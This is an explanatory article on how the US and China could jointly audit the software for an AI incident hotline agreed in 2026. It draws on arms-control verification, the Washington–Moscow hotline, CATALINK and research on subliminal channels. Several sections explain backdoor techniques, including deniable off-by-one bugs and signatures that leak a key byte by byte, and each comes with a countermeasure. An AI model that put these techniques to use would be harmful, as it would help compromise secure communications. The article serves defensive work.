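# How rival governments can audit shared cryptographic software

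## What each government needs to know about the code

Cryptographic software keeps messages secret, shows who sent them and exposes any change made on the way. Auditing it means checking that it does what its makers claim and nothing else. Companies and open-source projects often pay for such audits, and the author and auditor usually want the same result. Rival governments have a harder problem when they must rely on the same protocol, because each has intelligence services that would gain from a hidden weakness in the other's equipment. A protocol is the agreed set of rules for which messages each side sends, how it protects them and what it computes. Since both governments know the other could gain from a weakness, neither can accept the other's assurances about the code, or those of a contractor the other picked.

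The United States and China may have to solve this problem soon. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

### The agreement of September 2026

The White House announced the channel in a fact sheet late that Friday night, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its one sentence on the channel, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese text, published the next day by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has the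 same sentence in item seven, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also announce a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. Such differences are tolerable in diplomacy, but somebody will have to remove them before anyone can write software for the channel.

Neither sentence on the channel specifies what would trigger an alert, who would operate the link, how fast the other side must respond or what technology would carry the messages. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. One explanation comes from a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides meant to take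 up the specifics in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), which reported these remarks, the account also listed what the two sides needed to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report.

Progress since then has been slow, as far as the public can see. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reported that a week after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The earlier talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, and criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent again promised a direct alert channel, along with an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US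 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, what either side should do after an alert, or when the November exchange would take place.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm mood but unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that AI remain under human control. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What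 should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next") still listed the exchange as scheduled for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as writing after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If that is American policy, it seems unlikely that an international inspectorate will examine the code for both sides, and the two governments will have to examine it themselves.

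Whether the channel is an encrypted telephone or a message terminal, it will run software. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could misread a technical event as an attack. Weak software increases this risk, because an intruder could forge an alert, hold back a real one or change its wording. The equipment could also be used for spying, since it would sit in a government building in each capital, close to conversations and networks that the other side would like to monitor.

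### From specification to running machine

A program passes through several forms before it does anything, and people can tamper with each of them.

The first form is the specification, a precise written statement of what the software must do. For an incident channel, it might require that a terminal display an alert only if the alert carries a valid signature from the other government. Programmers turn the specification into source code, the text that people write and read. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. People can read a binary only with great effort. Finally, someone installs the binary on a machine, where it depends on the processor, the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) and the operating system.

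A backdoor is a weakness that someone adds deliberately to read, alter or control what the software handles. In the specification, it could be a number that looks arbitrary but that its proposer chose along with a secret shortcut for breaking the encryption. In the source code, it could be a fault in how the program makes its keys. Suppose the specification requires a secret key of 256 random bits, but a programmer writes code that draws only 32 bits at random and computes the rest from those. The keys look normal and messages decrypt properly, but there are only 2^32 possible keys, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in under five seconds. With 256 truly random bits, the same search would take more than 10^60 years.

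An attacker can compromise the software at the later stages even if the source code is clean. A doctored compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. A technician can swap the binary between the build and the installation. On the machine itself, altered firmware or an altered chip can copy keys out of memory while an unmodified program runs. Every update renews all of these risks because it sends a new binary through the same stages.

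A clean result at one stage gives little assurance if nobody checks the next. Later checks also won't catch a backdoor in the specification, because a program that correctly implements the specification will contain the same flaw.

Auditors use hashes and digital signatures at almost every stage. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. Different files with the same fingerprint must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding a pair with the best general method would take around 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. Two governments can therefore check that they hold the same program by reading the 64 characters to each other over the telephone, though a match does not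 show that the program is safe. A digital signature ties a file or message to a key. The signer computes it from the hash of the message with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check it with the signer's public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bits, but not that the signer was honest or that the key had not been stolen.

### Certification and equipment authentication

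Arms control inspectors faced a very similar problem long before anyone proposed an AI channel. To verify a limit on nuclear warheads, one country (the monitor) may have to bring a measuring device into a weapons facility owned by another (the host). The host fears that the device will record more than the treaty allows, while the monitor fears that the host has rigged it to falsely show compliance.

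*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes two processes that address these fears. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. In authentication, the monitor checks that the device gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it. Cryptographers use "authentication" to mean checking who sent a message, so "equipment authentication" is a clearer name for the monitor's task. Although the two parties want protection from opposite dangers, Brotz says both must check that the equipment "exhibits the agreed functionality and has no additional functionality".

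The second half of the test is harder to meet, and it depends on the specification. If the agreed requirements are specific and complete, any function they do not mention is forbidden, and an inspector who finds one does not have to argue about whether it is harmful. Vague requirements leave the inspector with no standard to apply. For example, a requirement that the terminal "shall keep a log" would permit a log of everything typed in the room.

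Each government also needs to know who last had sole control of the device. Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if that was the host, even if the host bought it in an ordinary shop. By this rule, if American and Chinese engineers assembled a terminal together and it then stood for a year in a Beijing ministry with no American present, Washington would count it as Chinese equipment.

The approach used in warhead monitoring mostly applies to an incident channel. As in a reciprocal treaty, each government has both roles. It hosts and must certify the terminal in its own capital, and it relies on the output of the terminal in the other capital. Certification works almost the same way in both settings. Equipment authentication is somewhat less useful for an incident channel, because a warhead monitor needs the device to catch the host lying, while no device can stop a government from typing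 a false alert into a terminal that works correctly. The receiving government mainly needs assurance that the message came from the other government and arrived unaltered. A digital signature can provide much of that assurance without any inspection of the sender's software, provided that the sender's private key is safe.

### Exact and functional comparison

To apply the test, an inspector needs something to compare the equipment with. Brotz arranges the development as a chain that starts from the agreed requirements and never loops back. At each step, the inspector compares the new output with the trusted output of the previous step. If the comparison succeeds, the new output becomes the trusted reference for the next step.

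The comparison can be exact or functional. An exact comparison requires a trusted copy. The inspector compares the binary on the machine with the trusted binary, either bit by bit or through their hashes, and a single differing bit means failure. A functional comparison is for cases where no trusted copy exists yet, or where the output can legitimately vary, as a binary does with the compiler and its settings. The inspector works out what the new output does and checks whether it matches what the earlier stage calls for. Comparing source code with the specification is functional, and so is the first comparison of a binary with its source code. Once the binary passes, it can serve as the trusted copy, and later checks on the installed machines can be exact.

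Exact comparison leaves very little doubt if the tool that reads the bits can be trusted. Functional comparison always leaves some, because the inspector must also establish that the program has "no additional functionality". An inspector can confirm an agreed function by trying it, but ruling out every other function would require knowing what the program does with every possible input, and a message of only 32 bytes can take 2^256 values. A backdoor triggered by just one of those values will pass any test that people have time to run. Reading the code helps, because a reader may notice the special case. Formal proof, a mathematical proof that a computer checks, also helps. It can cover all inputs at once, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely, and the statement may not capture the right property.

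According to Brotz, many tools for functional comparison were research topics or did not exist in 2019. The paper proposes measuring such tools by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that a tool identifies as matches, and specificity is the share of altered outputs that it identifies as altered. One organisation would prepare honest and altered versions, and another would examine them without being told which were which.

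Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government puts the chance that the other side has altered a binary at 10%. It uses a method with a sensitivity of 90% (the share of unaltered binaries it reports as matches) and a specificity of 95% (the share of altered binaries it reports as mismatches). If the method reports a match, the chance of an alteration falls to about 0.6%. If it reports a mismatch, the chance rises only to about 51%, so nearly half of all alarms would fall on an honest partner, which is a serious error between rivals. The 0.6% figure is also too low when the other side is a hostile intelligence service. Blind trials measure how often a method catches the alterations that the testers thought of, and such a service will look for the kind that the method misses. The measured specificity is then closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

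For this reason it is better to replace functional comparisons with exact ones wherever possible, and to do the remaining functional ones early and slowly, with both sides' experts present. Brotz says one partner could build the complete system alone and present it for inspection at the end, but expects that inspection to be harder and less certain.

### Honest bugs and planted ones

Functional comparison will find bugs, and most of them will be accidental. All sizable software has bugs, and some let an attacker in. A planted bug differs from an accidental one in its author's intent, which auditors cannot determine from the code.

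Suppose a program reserves space for an alert of 512 characters, numbered 0 to 511. The correct check accepts position *n* only if *n* < 512. If the programmer writes *n* ≤ 512 instead, the program will accept one character too many and write it over whatever comes next in memory. Tired programmers often make this mistake. A programmer who wanted a way in could make it deliberately, after arranging for the next item in memory to be the marker that records whether the signature was valid. A reviewer who finds the error sees only one wrong symbol, so if the programmer says it was an accident, nobody can prove otherwise.

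A backdoor disguised as an ordinary bug is deniable, but anyone who finds it can use it, even against the government that planted it if both sides run the same program. An attacker who wants sole use of a backdoor will prefer one that needs a secret key, like the number with the hidden shortcut, but that kind is harder to pass off as an accident.

Auditors from rival governments should therefore require the removal of any function outside the specification, whoever wrote it, and should not try to establish why it was added. This rule also makes it easier for a government to accept a correction, because it can do so without admitting wrongdoing. The drawback is that a side that keeps planting faults loses only the ones reviewers find. But if each discovery started a quarrel about espionage, the audit would probably end before it had found much.

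The two governments first decide whether to write separate programs or share one, because separate programs leave far less to inspect jointly. Then they agree on the protocol, including its algorithms and constants. Their experts review the source code and, for the parts where a mistake would do most damage, prove that it matches the protocol. Next they check that the binary was built from the reviewed source and that the compiler added nothing. Finally, they check the installed machines and agree on a procedure for approving updates. An alert channel that carries a few short messages may not need every step in full, but the governments have to finish the steps it does need before the first emergency, when neither side will have time to read code.

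## Choosing a design that needs little joint audit

A government can audit its own code in private, with its own experts, and as thoroughly as it likes. A joint audit is slower and leaves more doubt, so the two governments should first look for a design in which neither has to run much of the other's code. They could build a message link with a separate program at each end, set up a secure multi-party computation, or run one shared program in a protected part of a processor.

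### What each design exposes

In a message link, each government can write its own program from the agreed specification. With these separate implementations, the terminal in Washington runs American code, the terminal in Beijing runs Chinese code, and only messages pass between them. The other government already receives every message, so it would gain nothing from a backdoor that revealed them. The main fear is that its software will open a way into one's own network, but neither government runs the other's software in this design.

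A malicious counterpart can still send a message that exploits a bug in the receiving program, such as a failure to reject 513 characters in a space for 512. Each government can reduce this risk without the other's help by accepting only a few kinds of fixed-size message. It can also keep the terminal off all other networks and have an operator carry each alert onward on paper, so that an intruder would control only that machine. Inspecting the counterpart's code would not prevent it from sending a false alert, ignoring a real one or leaking what it receives.

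A message link doesn't help two governments compare secrets that neither will send. Suppose each keeps a list of hashes of stolen AI model files, and they want to learn only which files appear on both lists. Secure multi-party computation is a family of methods for such tasks. Each side runs its own software on its own list, and the two programs exchange random-looking data from which they can work out the agreed answer and nothing more. Many of these methods split a secret into shares. For example, the digit 7 might be split into 9 and 8, which add up to 17, and dropping the tens gives 7. Either share alone is consistent with every digit from 0 to 9. The programs calculate on the shares and combine only the shares of the answer.

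A malicious participant in such a computation can lie about its input. It could fill its list with a million guesses and learn which of them the other side holds, unless the rules cap the list's length. It can often stop as soon as it has the answer, leaving the other side without one. Some protocols are secure only if both sides follow the rules, so rivals would need a more complicated one that withstands cheating. The governments would jointly audit the protocol and its proof, and each would check its own code, where a mistake could expose its own secrets.

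A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation and can report a signed hash of it. Both governments would check the hash, send their secrets to the program and receive only the agreed answer. This is much faster than multi-party computation, but a government that had a backdoor in the program or broke into the processor could take all the secrets the other side had entered. Researchers have broken into such processors several times. Both governments would therefore have to trust the source code, the compiler, the binary, the chip and the manufacturer's signing key. Intel and AMD, two of the main manufacturers, are American companies, which would concern Beijing.

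Incident alerts are meant for the other government to read, so nothing in them needs to be hidden from it. A message link is enough, and either of the other designs would require much more joint auditing for no benefit. If the two governments later want to compare confidential test results, they can build a separate system for that.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union built a message link of this kind in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. The new line carried teleprinter text rather than voice.

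Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), a copy of which is kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States supplied the encoding machines for the Moscow terminal and the Soviet Union paid for them. Each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it sent, and the embassies delivered them. According to Crypto Museum, the Soviets had insisted on producing their own keys, and the machines came from STK, a Norwegian firm that passed for neutral although the American company ITT owned it. The ownership mattered less because the secrecy came from the tapes and the machine did very little.

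The machines used a one-time pad, a method that combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses any part of the key. Cryptosmith's *One-Time Pads* (2007) explains that Soviet spies did this by hand with digits, adding without carrying, so that 7 + 7 gives 4. If the message is 7402 and the key is 7839, the sender adds them this way and transmits 4231. The recipient subtracts 7839 without borrowing and gets 7402 back.

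An eavesdropper who sees 4231 learns only that the message has four digits. Every four-digit message has exactly one key that turns it into 4231; for 1111, that key is 3120. If all 10,000 keys are equally likely, no amount of computing can reveal which message was sent. The protection fails if the sender reuses a key, because subtracting one intercepted text from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages.

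The drawback is that both ends must store as much key as they will ever have text to send. Schneier (2009), in *The History of One-Time Pads and the Origins of SIGABA*, calls the method "theoretically unbreakable, but practically very weak". The method also does not authenticate messages, as Kicksecure's *Physical One-time Pad* warns. An intruder who knows that the first digit of the message is 7 can change the transmitted 4 to a 5, and the recipient will read 8402. An incident channel would therefore also need a signature or a similar check.

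Only the terminals could decrypt the messages, so nobody had to trust the stations in between with the contents. A December 1983 article in *Cryptolog*, the in-house magazine of the US National Security Agency, described the satellite station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where the technicians could not read the traffic they relayed. They could have interrupted it, but the link was down for only 35 minutes that year.

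### American devices and American keys in Moscow

In 1984 the two governments added fax machines. *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (U.S. Department of State, 1984) calls for security devices with microprocessors that "combine the digital facsimile output with buffered random data" from ordinary 5-inch floppy disks. The system was still a one-time pad, with the random data on disk instead of tape. Crypto Museum identifies the devices as standard IBM personal computers. At the agreed speed of 4,800 bits per second, a 360-kilobyte disk, a common size at the time, would have lasted about ten minutes. Crypto Museum gives a speed of 6 to 15 seconds a page, so one disk was enough for 40 to 100 pages.

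The United States supplied the security devices, the disk drives and the fax machines, and the Soviet side paid for most of the equipment. At first the United States was also to supply the key disks for both sides. Once the Soviet side could make its own, each side would supply keys to the other.

The Soviet leadership would therefore have American computers with American keys at one of its terminals. Washington was the intended reader of every Soviet fax and could learn nothing more about them by keeping copies of the disks, so the arrangement was less risky than it sounds. The agreement contains no inspection procedure, but we can work out what Soviet engineers had to check.

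The engineers had to establish that the device combined the fax data with the key and did nothing else. They could feed it a known page and a disk holding a known key, calculate the correct output themselves and compare it bit by bit with what the device produced. Since the page and the key completely determine the encrypted data, they could even repeat the comparison for every real transmission. They would have needed their own recording of the fax data and a copy of each used key, and they would have had to guard the key copies closely because a thief could use them to decrypt recorded traffic. The comparison would catch a device that hid extra data in the encrypted fax, but not one with a concealed radio transmitter or microphone. To protect against those, the engineers had to open the machines, shield the room and keep the equipment off every other Soviet network.

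An IBM personal computer can start up from a program on a floppy disk, so each disk of keys could also deliver new software. Soviet engineers had to make sure that the device treated everything on the disk as key data.

The Soviets could not check whether the keys were good. Statistical tests can find crude patterns, but they cannot distinguish truly random digits from the output of a well-made generator or show whether a third country has a copy of the keys. As long as the Americans made all the disks, the Soviets depended on American care to keep their messages secret from everyone else.

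Britain and Russia shared the risk more evenly in 1992 by agreeing to set up two telephone lines between Downing Street and the Kremlin, one with a British encryption system and the other with a Russian one. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of Direct Secure Telephone Links* (UK Government, 1993), each government gave the other "full technical design information" so that the other could verify its system. Until the systems were ready, the leaders would speak without encryption. That would be a poor start for an AI channel, because alerts are easier to forge on an unprotected line. The two countries replaced this arrangement with the *Agreement on the Organisation of the Direct Encrypted Communications System* (UK Government, 2011), under which their agencies jointly choose the encryption devices. They no longer need two separate systems, but both sides must trust the same device.

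### CATALINK

A newer proposal, CATALINK, gives each government far more control over its own equipment. It is a design for a text hotline between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach at workshops in 2019, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs the project.

*Last Chance* (2020), a report from the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, describes the design in detail. Each leader has a small computer, the Puck, that only encrypts, sends and receives short messages. A separate network carries the encrypted messages by whatever route still works, including radio links between ships. The software and hardware designs are open to everyone. Each government builds its own Pucks. It designs the processor itself or picks a published design,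 then has it made at a factory it trusts. Officials exchange secret keys in person before any crisis. In the best case, starting the device, sending a message and making a first translation takes about ten minutes, and the two sides could shorten this by agreeing and translating messages in advance.

Each sender also chooses the cipher, the method of encryption, for its own messages. The designers did not want to require the American standard AES, because that might put other governments off. Berson (2024) recalls in *The AES Project* that early suspicions of a trap door slowed the uptake of DES, the previous American standard. Letting each sender choose removes much of the reason for distrust, because if Beijing picked a cipher that it could secretly break, it could use the weakness only to read its own messages. But every recipient needs code for every sender's cipher, which is manageable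 with two governments and less attractive with nine.

Grosse (2019), in *Security at Extreme Scales*, argues for keeping the system small. Gmail and related products depend on some two billion lines of code. In his view, Google protects them reasonably well, but only with a very large staff that continuously finds and repairs faults. With a hotline, there is no second chance after a break-in. Nuclear-armed states will not trust anyone's assurances on existential matters, so sceptics must be able to check the whole system themselves, which requires it to be many orders of magnitude smaller. He envisions something closer to a Unix computer of the late 1970s than to a modern desktop. He regards the borrowed components in ordinary applications as the biggest risk in the software supply, because each can change without the user noticing. However, such a simple machine cannot run most existing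 programs, and its operators need training.

Grosse also wants rivals to write the code together, under a review so strict that Americans would be comfortable running software "originally written by adversaries". That is considerably more ambitious than separate implementations. A shared program gets more reviewers, but a flaw that they all miss affects every government that uses it. A program small enough to review is also small enough for each government to write its own version, and for two governments, separate versions seem the safer way to apply Grosse's argument.

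He set out the encryption in *Hotline Cryptography*. *Security Through Simplicity* (Grosse, 2020) describes its aim as a system that can resist well-resourced adversaries and is still "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors". The paper and a prototype are public in his online repository, *hotline* (n2vi). The prototype has exchanged a few messages, and its description calls it "a long way from a product ready for real-world use". The description gives no line count, although the prototype is meant to explore how small such a system can be. The code that handles messages on the Puck is a single file written in the programming language Go. Counting the lines of that file would understate the work of an audit, because a Go program also includes parts of Go's standard library.

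CATALINK has not progressed much beyond this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) still called it a blueprint in March, after a Geneva workshop where Grosse spoke. The Swiss and German governments support the project, but *The CATALINK Brief*, also from the institute, postpones the steps that would prepare states to use the system until "states express interest". Washington and Beijing therefore have no finished product to adopt, but they could use the small terminal and the national supply chains and leave out the network meant to survive a nuclear war.

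### Combining keys and ciphers from both sides

The Soviet side in 1984 had to rely on American keys, at least for a time. Two governments can avoid this by using a key from each. Adding the American key 7839 to the earlier message, 7402, gives 4231, and then adding a Chinese key, 5514, gives 9745. A spy who has stolen the Chinese key can subtract it but gets only 4231, which the American key still protects. If the spy has stolen the American key instead, the Chinese key still protects the message. The message therefore stays secret if either key is random and unknown to the spy.

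The keys must also be independent. If a Chinese official saw 7839 before supplying the second key, the official could supply 3271. The two keys would add up to 0000, and the message would be sent unencrypted. The governments can prevent this by exchanging sealed disks at the same moment. Alternatively, each can first hand over a hash of its key and reveal the key only once it has the other's hash. If the key is long and random, the hash reveals nothing useful about it, and the government that sent the hash cannot switch to a different key afterwards. The benefit of using two keys is also lost if a thief can copy both from the same safe.

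A counterpart that wants a third country to read the messages can pass them on, so combining keys protects mainly against a counterpart that is careless or has a spy in its key factory.

One-time pads need a steady supply of disks, whereas a modern cipher can protect a large amount of text with a 256-bit key. The security then depends on the cipher, but the governments can combine two ciphers so that only one needs to be sound. The sender encrypts the message with an American cipher, then encrypts the result with a Chinese one, using a different key. Anyone who could break this combination could also break the American cipher alone. They would take text encrypted with it, add the Chinese layer with a key of their own choosing, and apply the same attack. The combination is therefore secure if the American cipher is sound. If the Chinese cipher is the sound one, it hides everything about the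 text underneath except its length, so all alerts should have the same length.

This argument fails if both layers use the same key. Many ciphers encrypt a message by adding a stream of bits to it without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the same stream twice therefore restores the original message. A malicious designer could build a cipher that, given the same key, generates the same stream as the other country's cipher, so that the second layer removes the first. The programs also need separation, because a malicious one on the same machine could read the other's key from memory. The simplest remedy is for each government to write its own code for both published ciphers, which lets it combine the two countries' algorithms without running foreign software.

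The governments can combine signatures in a similar way. If a terminal accepts an alert only with two valid signatures, made by different methods with separate keys, a forger must break both methods. But a fault in either method makes the terminal reject a genuine alert. The parallel lines between London and Moscow had the opposite weakness. One line could replace the other after a failure, but each depended on a single country's encryption. For an incident channel, a lost alert may be worse than one that a third country reads. The governments should decide in advance what operators do when only one signature is valid, such as confirming the alert by telephone.

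### The cost of writing everything twice

With separate implementations, the two governments pay for two teams of programmers, two sets of tests and two private audits. For a program that only sends short texts, this is probably cheaper than negotiating access to each other's code. But both governments need the skills to do the work. The Americans made the first key disks in 1984 because the Soviet side could not yet make them.

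Programs by different authors may also be incompatible. Suppose the specification allows 512 bytes for the text of an alert but does not say how to encode Chinese characters. A common character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual international encoding, and two in the Chinese standard GB 18030, so an alert can hold up to 170 such characters in the first and 256 in the second. If the Chinese terminal uses one encoding and the American terminal uses the other, an alert with a valid signature can appear on the screen as gibberish. The 1984 agreement avoided this problem by requiring fax machines of the same make and model at both ends, but that requirement also put American machines in Moscow.

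A better remedy is for the governments to agree on a set of sample messages and keys, with the exact bits that each program must produce from them. Each team can check its own program against these samples, and then both teams can test the terminals together. Tests should continue once the channel is in service, as they did on the hotline, where operators sent a test message every hour.

These tests will not reveal a mistake in the specification, whether honest or planted. For example, the specification might require a valid signature on every alert but not a date or serial number. An intruder could then record a genuine alert and send it again six months later. The signature would still be valid, and both governments' programs would accept the old alert as new. With separate implementations, the protocol specification is therefore the one document that the two governments must still examine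 together with great care.

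## Agreeing on the protocol, its algorithms and its constants

The governments have to examine the specification before anyone reads code, because a normal-looking message can have room for information that nobody agreed to send. This is much harder to notice than a missing serial number. Cryptographers call it a subliminal channel, and they learned about it from a plan to count American missiles.

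### The missile-counting device

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), by a cryptographer at Sandia, describes a protocol that the United States was considering in 1978. It would show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, but not which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, giant trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among the silos, so a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos.

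The count depended on a sealed device in each silo. According to a 2018 account on ScienceBlogs, the device contained a transmitter, a self-destruct mechanism, a Soviet-built cryptographic module and sensors that could detect a missile. When the Soviets sent a query, the device would reply "missile" or "no missile" with a signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. More than 100 "missile" replies would mean that the Americans had broken the agreement.

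The American company TRW had developed the system with the NSA, and all the experts had approved it by the time it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviets, who would build the module, would also control how it computed the signatures. If it could produce two different valid signatures for the same answer, the Americans would see a correct reply either way, but Moscow would learn one extra bit from which signature arrived. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. The earliest versions of the trick could hide only about two bits in each reply, but five replies would still reveal a location, and the Soviets could then aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

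The NSA thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

Some of the story is doubtful. The ScienceBlogs writer could not work out the original attack from Simmons's history, which he wrote about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader objected that SALT II, the arms treaty in the story, did not require cuts to the Minuteman force, and the writer wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX, a later missile. That mistake would not explain the story's numbers, since the MX plan that President Carter announced in 1979 had 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. Simmons is also the only source for the claim that all the experts had approved the protocol.

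The cryptography is settled, because Simmons published constructions that anyone can check. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) describes a one-bit version with two secret keys, in which a message produced with either key is valid under the same public key. The host of the channel can decrypt every message and find exactly the expected text, yet still miss the extra bit conveyed by the choice of key.

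### When host and monitor both expect deceit

Sandia also worked on sensors for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The sensors would be buried in the host country and report to the monitor, and each side assumed that the other would cheat. The host might alter the readings, or disown a genuine one by claiming that a defector had stolen the key, and the monitor might invent a violation.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) presented a solution that chains together two or more authentication channels, one from each party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed. With two parties, a unit from the monitor and a unit from the host would each authenticate every reading. None of the data has to be secret, so the host can read everything that leaves its territory. A forger would need the cooperation of every party, and an outside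 arbiter can check the result. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers wanted the keys to be generated inside the sensor package after both sides had sealed it, so that no official on either side had a copy. This was meant to address the excuse that a defector had leaked the keys.

The solution protects only the data the sensor produces and assumes that the sensor itself works. An incident channel could use the same idea for signed receipts. The sender signs the alert, the receiving terminal signs a reply that contains the alert's hash, and both governments store the pair. Neither government can then easily deny the exchange, but every additional signature is another place to hide information.

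### Leaking a key in 32 messages

Many signature methods draw a new random number for each signature, and that number can carry a hidden message. Simmons used as an example a method that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s. The signer has a secret key *u* and draws a random number *r*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a number *x* from *r*, then chooses a number *y* so that *m* and *ux* + *ry* leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number. The signature is the pair *x* and *y*.

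As a small example, suppose the secret key is 7, the divisor is 22 and the message is 17. To pass the number 5 to an accomplice, the signer uses it as *r*, which gives *x* = 20 and *y* = 15. The equation holds because 7 × 20 + 5 × 15 = 215, which leaves 17 when divided by 22. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody can recover *r* from it without the secret key. An accomplice who knows the secret key can solve the equation for *r* and get 5. Simmons showed that the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

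A cruder method works even if the accomplice does not have the signing key, and can be used to steal it. Suppose a corrupt program in the Washington terminal is designed to leak a 256-bit signing key, which is 32 bytes. It signs an alert and compares the last 8 bits of the signature with the first byte of the key. If they differ, it discards the signature, draws a new random number and signs again. A match takes 256 attempts on average, or about a fortieth of a second at 10,000 signatures a second, which no operator will notice. The next alert carries the second byte, and after 32 messages an eavesdropper has the whole key and can forge American alerts. At the hotline's rate of one test message an hour, the theft would take about 32 hours.

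Every one of the 32 signatures is valid, so tests between the two terminals would find nothing. The program can also scramble each byte with a number known only to the thief, which makes the endings look random. Computing time limits how much it can hide, because each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts. Sixteen bits would take 65,536 attempts, or between six and seven seconds. BitBox's *anti klepto explained protection against leaking private keys* describes the same attack on devices that, like the BitBox, store Bitcoin keys, and estimates that a few dozen signatures can be enough to extract everything needed to steal the owner's coins.

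### Taking away the signer's choice

The most direct remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. RSA, a public-key method, can work this way, and *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends it where subliminal channels are unacceptable. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) proves that unique signatures resist every kind of tampering that still produces a valid signature on every message. It also shows that for a broad class of randomised methods, one random bit per signature is enough to leak the key eventually.

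A deterministic method, in which an honest signer always produces the same signature for the same message, is not enough. EdDSA, a popular modern method, calculates its "random" number from the secret key and the message. The recipient does not have the key, so they cannot check that the signer did this. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* demonstrates a high-capacity hidden channel in such signatures and concludes that no existing countermeasure sufficiently protects network protocols.

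ML-DSA, the American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a signing device, says that ML-DSA has randomised and deterministic variants and that its middle-sized version produces 3,309-byte signatures. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, altered an existing ML-DSA program so that each signature of that size carried 3,168 hidden bytes, about 96% of the total. Unmodified programs accepted these signatures. A thief needs part of the signing key to read the hidden bytes, so would use the channel to take something else, such as passwords or documents that the terminal can reach.

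Unique signatures have limits too. A corrupt program could behave correctly until it receives one particular message, then output the secret key in place of a signature. A separate device on the outgoing line can stop this by checking every signature before letting the message pass. The program could also signal through timing, such as by sending in an even-numbered second for 0 and an odd-numbered one for 1. The device can remove most of that channel by releasing messages only at fixed times, which adds a short delay.

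If the governments want to keep a randomised method, the signer can generate its random number jointly with a second machine. Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil* describes a version for Bitcoin devices. The second machine picks a random value and first sends only a commitment to it, much like the hashes of keys that the governments could exchange. The signer then commits to its own number. The second machine next reveals its value, which the signer must mix in, and checks from the finished signature that the signer did so. The signer cannot steer the result because it committed to its number before receiving the other value.

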